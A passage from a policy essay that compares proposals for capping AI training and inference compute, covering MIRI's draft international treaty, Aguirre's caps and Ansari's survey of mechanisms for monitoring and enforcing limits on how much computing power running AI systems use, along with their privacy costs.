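Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions. As many other countries as possible would join.

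The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only methods on an approved list. The draft also prohibits using more than 10²³ FLOP to train existing models further.

In a separate post on these thresholds, MIRI adds that by the time anyone can test a dangerous model, it may be too late to contain it. Since nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, MIRI wants the limit set well below the compute used to train the leading models of 2025. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. One reader replied that people would resist such a low limit because current laws do not treat models of that size as advanced.

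Scher and colleagues propose giving countries 120 days to move all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them. They chose this threshold by considering how long illegal training would take. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Very few individuals own that many H100s, since 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.

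The line also happens to keep unmonitored AI workforces small. At full rated speed, 16 H100s could generate about 79,000 tokens per second with the model used above, equivalent to about 9,400 people thinking, or 280 to 2,800 workers by METR's figures. In practice, the numbers would be several times lower.

### Running existing models under the treaty

Companies could keep running existing models inside the declared facilities. The draft does not limit how many instances they run or how fast. If every country joined, all the H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, more than 15 million, could run existing models under supervision. Their combined rated speed is about 150 times the cap Aguirre proposes for a single system.

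Inspectors would mainly have to tell whether chips were running models or training them. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running does, so slow cables would largely restrict a cluster to running models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and heat, and repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. The agreement's technical body could limit the chips' FLOP/s or memory bandwidth if this made training easier to detect. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

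Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft agreement leaves out direct controls on inference because it wasn't obvious that the models of August 2025 could bring superintelligence much closer just by being run. They also think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that existing models are doing nothing dangerous. But they say that governments would have to control inference too once a model could cause a catastrophe or automate a large part of AI development. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 suggests that such automation is closer than when they wrote the draft. An agreement signed now might therefore need rules on running AI that the draft doesn't contain.

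Two other articles would limit AI workforces indirectly. One prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer, and presumably applies whether people or AI agents do the work. The other lets the leading countries limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. The limit is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement, but it would also slow growth in the number of AI instances the world can run.

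### Ansari's survey of monitoring tools

Limiting the computing power used to run AI requires knowing how much a model uses, whether the records are accurate and how to stop use above the limit. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for doing this, of which six monitor running models, seven verify the evidence and seven enforce rules.

He rated each mechanism by how close it is to use. A mechanism counts as "currently deployable" if a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" means about two to three years of further work, and "requires R&D" means five to ten years. "Speculative" means nobody has put the idea into production. He based the ratings on technical documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and on a lighter review of Amazon's. Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating.

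Fifteen mechanisms are currently deployable, two are near-term, two require R&D and one is speculative. These are the ones most relevant to the number and speed of instances:

| Mechanism | What it does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Records the tokens each request reads and writes | Currently deployable |
| Reasoning and cache accounting | Separates hidden reasoning, answers and reused text | Currently deployable |
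| Rate limits | Cap the requests or tokens each customer can use | Currently deployable |
| Suspension | Slows or cuts off a customer's access | Currently deployable |
| Secure enclaves | Let an outsider confirm which model ran, in protected hardware | Near-term |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prove that a given model produced an output without revealing the model | Requires R&D |
| Energy monitoring | Measures the electricity used by each request | Speculative |

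A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports a weighted agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The weighting penalises small disagreements less than large ones, and without it the score is 0.53. Both scores are imprecise because they are based on only seven mechanisms.

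"Currently deployable" is a modest standard, since providers already count tokens to bill customers and set rate limits to share out their chips and prevent abuse. Anthropic's highest standard tier allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens per minute. The 64 agents that rewrote Bun read about 5 million tokens per minute on average, mostly from the cache, so an ordinary customer might run a few such projects at once but not a workforce of millions. These limits apply to customers, so a separate limit is needed for a laboratory's own agents, which are the most likely to do AI research on a large scale.

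### Who the tools would work against

Ansari also asked how well each mechanism would work against people who did not want to comply. He considered developers, companies that run models, users and people who modify models, each at three levels of resources. Of the twenty mechanisms, he rated thirteen adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against one with the resources of a state.

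He rated none of the mechanisms adequate against a state that runs models itself. Seventeen were inadequate, and three offered partial protection: secure enclaves, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limits. Most rely on the operator to keep honest records and apply the rules, and a state that operates its own data centres has no outside company to do this.

A country could use today's tools to regulate its own AI companies much sooner than rival countries could use them to check each other. Scher and colleagues want inspectors inside data centres because they think current chips are not secure enough for remote monitoring. They cite an estimate that suitable security features would take two to five years to develop. Aguirre believes the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version. If he is wrong, his international agreement would also need physical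 inspections, at least at first.

### Ordinary use and privacy

One objection is that limits on running compute would take useful services away from people. Under Aguirre's rule, ordinary use would hardly change because separate conversations count as separate systems. If regulators instead counted a company's whole service as one system, OpenAI would already have exceeded the cap on running compute in late 2025 and would have had to turn users away.

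The treaty would have greater drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, that industry and investors would lose money and that the United States would give up its lead. They argue that existing models would remain available, and that avoiding even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies these losses. But if the leading countries held chip production close to replacement level while demand kept rising, AI services could become much more expensive. Small owners might also have to move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

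Privacy is harder to protect when regulators monitor running models than when they monitor training, because inference includes people's private questions and documents, while a training run is one large project inside a company. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance and says it is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow monitoring in the necessary detail.

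Aguirre replies that chips could report only how much they compute, without revealing data or models, and that the reporting software could be open for anyone to inspect. This would be enough to measure a cluster's total speed. But his definition of a system depends on which instances can influence each other, which can't be determined from a count of operations. A regulator might have to examine communication between instances in a busy data centre, or treat the whole cluster as one system and restrict ordinary services.

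Critics also worry that a government that controls chips could abuse that power. Aguirre acknowledges that his plan looks a lot like nationalising computation, though he prefers this to a government taking over the most powerful AI. Scher and colleagues argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could control superintelligence, and that this would threaten democracy more than inspections would.

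### Efficiency gains and open models

A fixed cap permits more capable AI every year as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year. If that rate applied to the most advanced models, 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve after five years what takes almost 10²⁹ FLOP at the start. The cap on running AI would weaken too, because each year more instances of the same capability could run under it, as they could on any fixed stock of chips.

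Aguirre answers that the international agency could lower the caps. Eventually, though, the limits would apply to ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the smallest cluster inspectors need to monitor would shrink by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of 16 H100s would fall below one H100 within three years.

This is their main reason for restricting research on algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough for governments to keep in contact with them, interview them and protect whistleblowers. They say that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, and that the ban should not cover research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. But officials would have to decide whether a more efficient method for one application would also help to build general AI, which may be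 hard to tell.

Ansari notes that when a person runs an open model on a private computer, no provider can keep records or limit use. He concludes that governments would have to regulate the hardware instead. The treaty would do this for clusters above 16 H100s, and its limit on further training would restrict large improvements to models that people had already downloaded. Someone with a smaller cluster could still run hundreds or perhaps thousands of AI workers without supervision. That is far fewer than the populations Karnofsky or Aschenbrenner describe, but it could be enough for a crime that needs only one capable agent.
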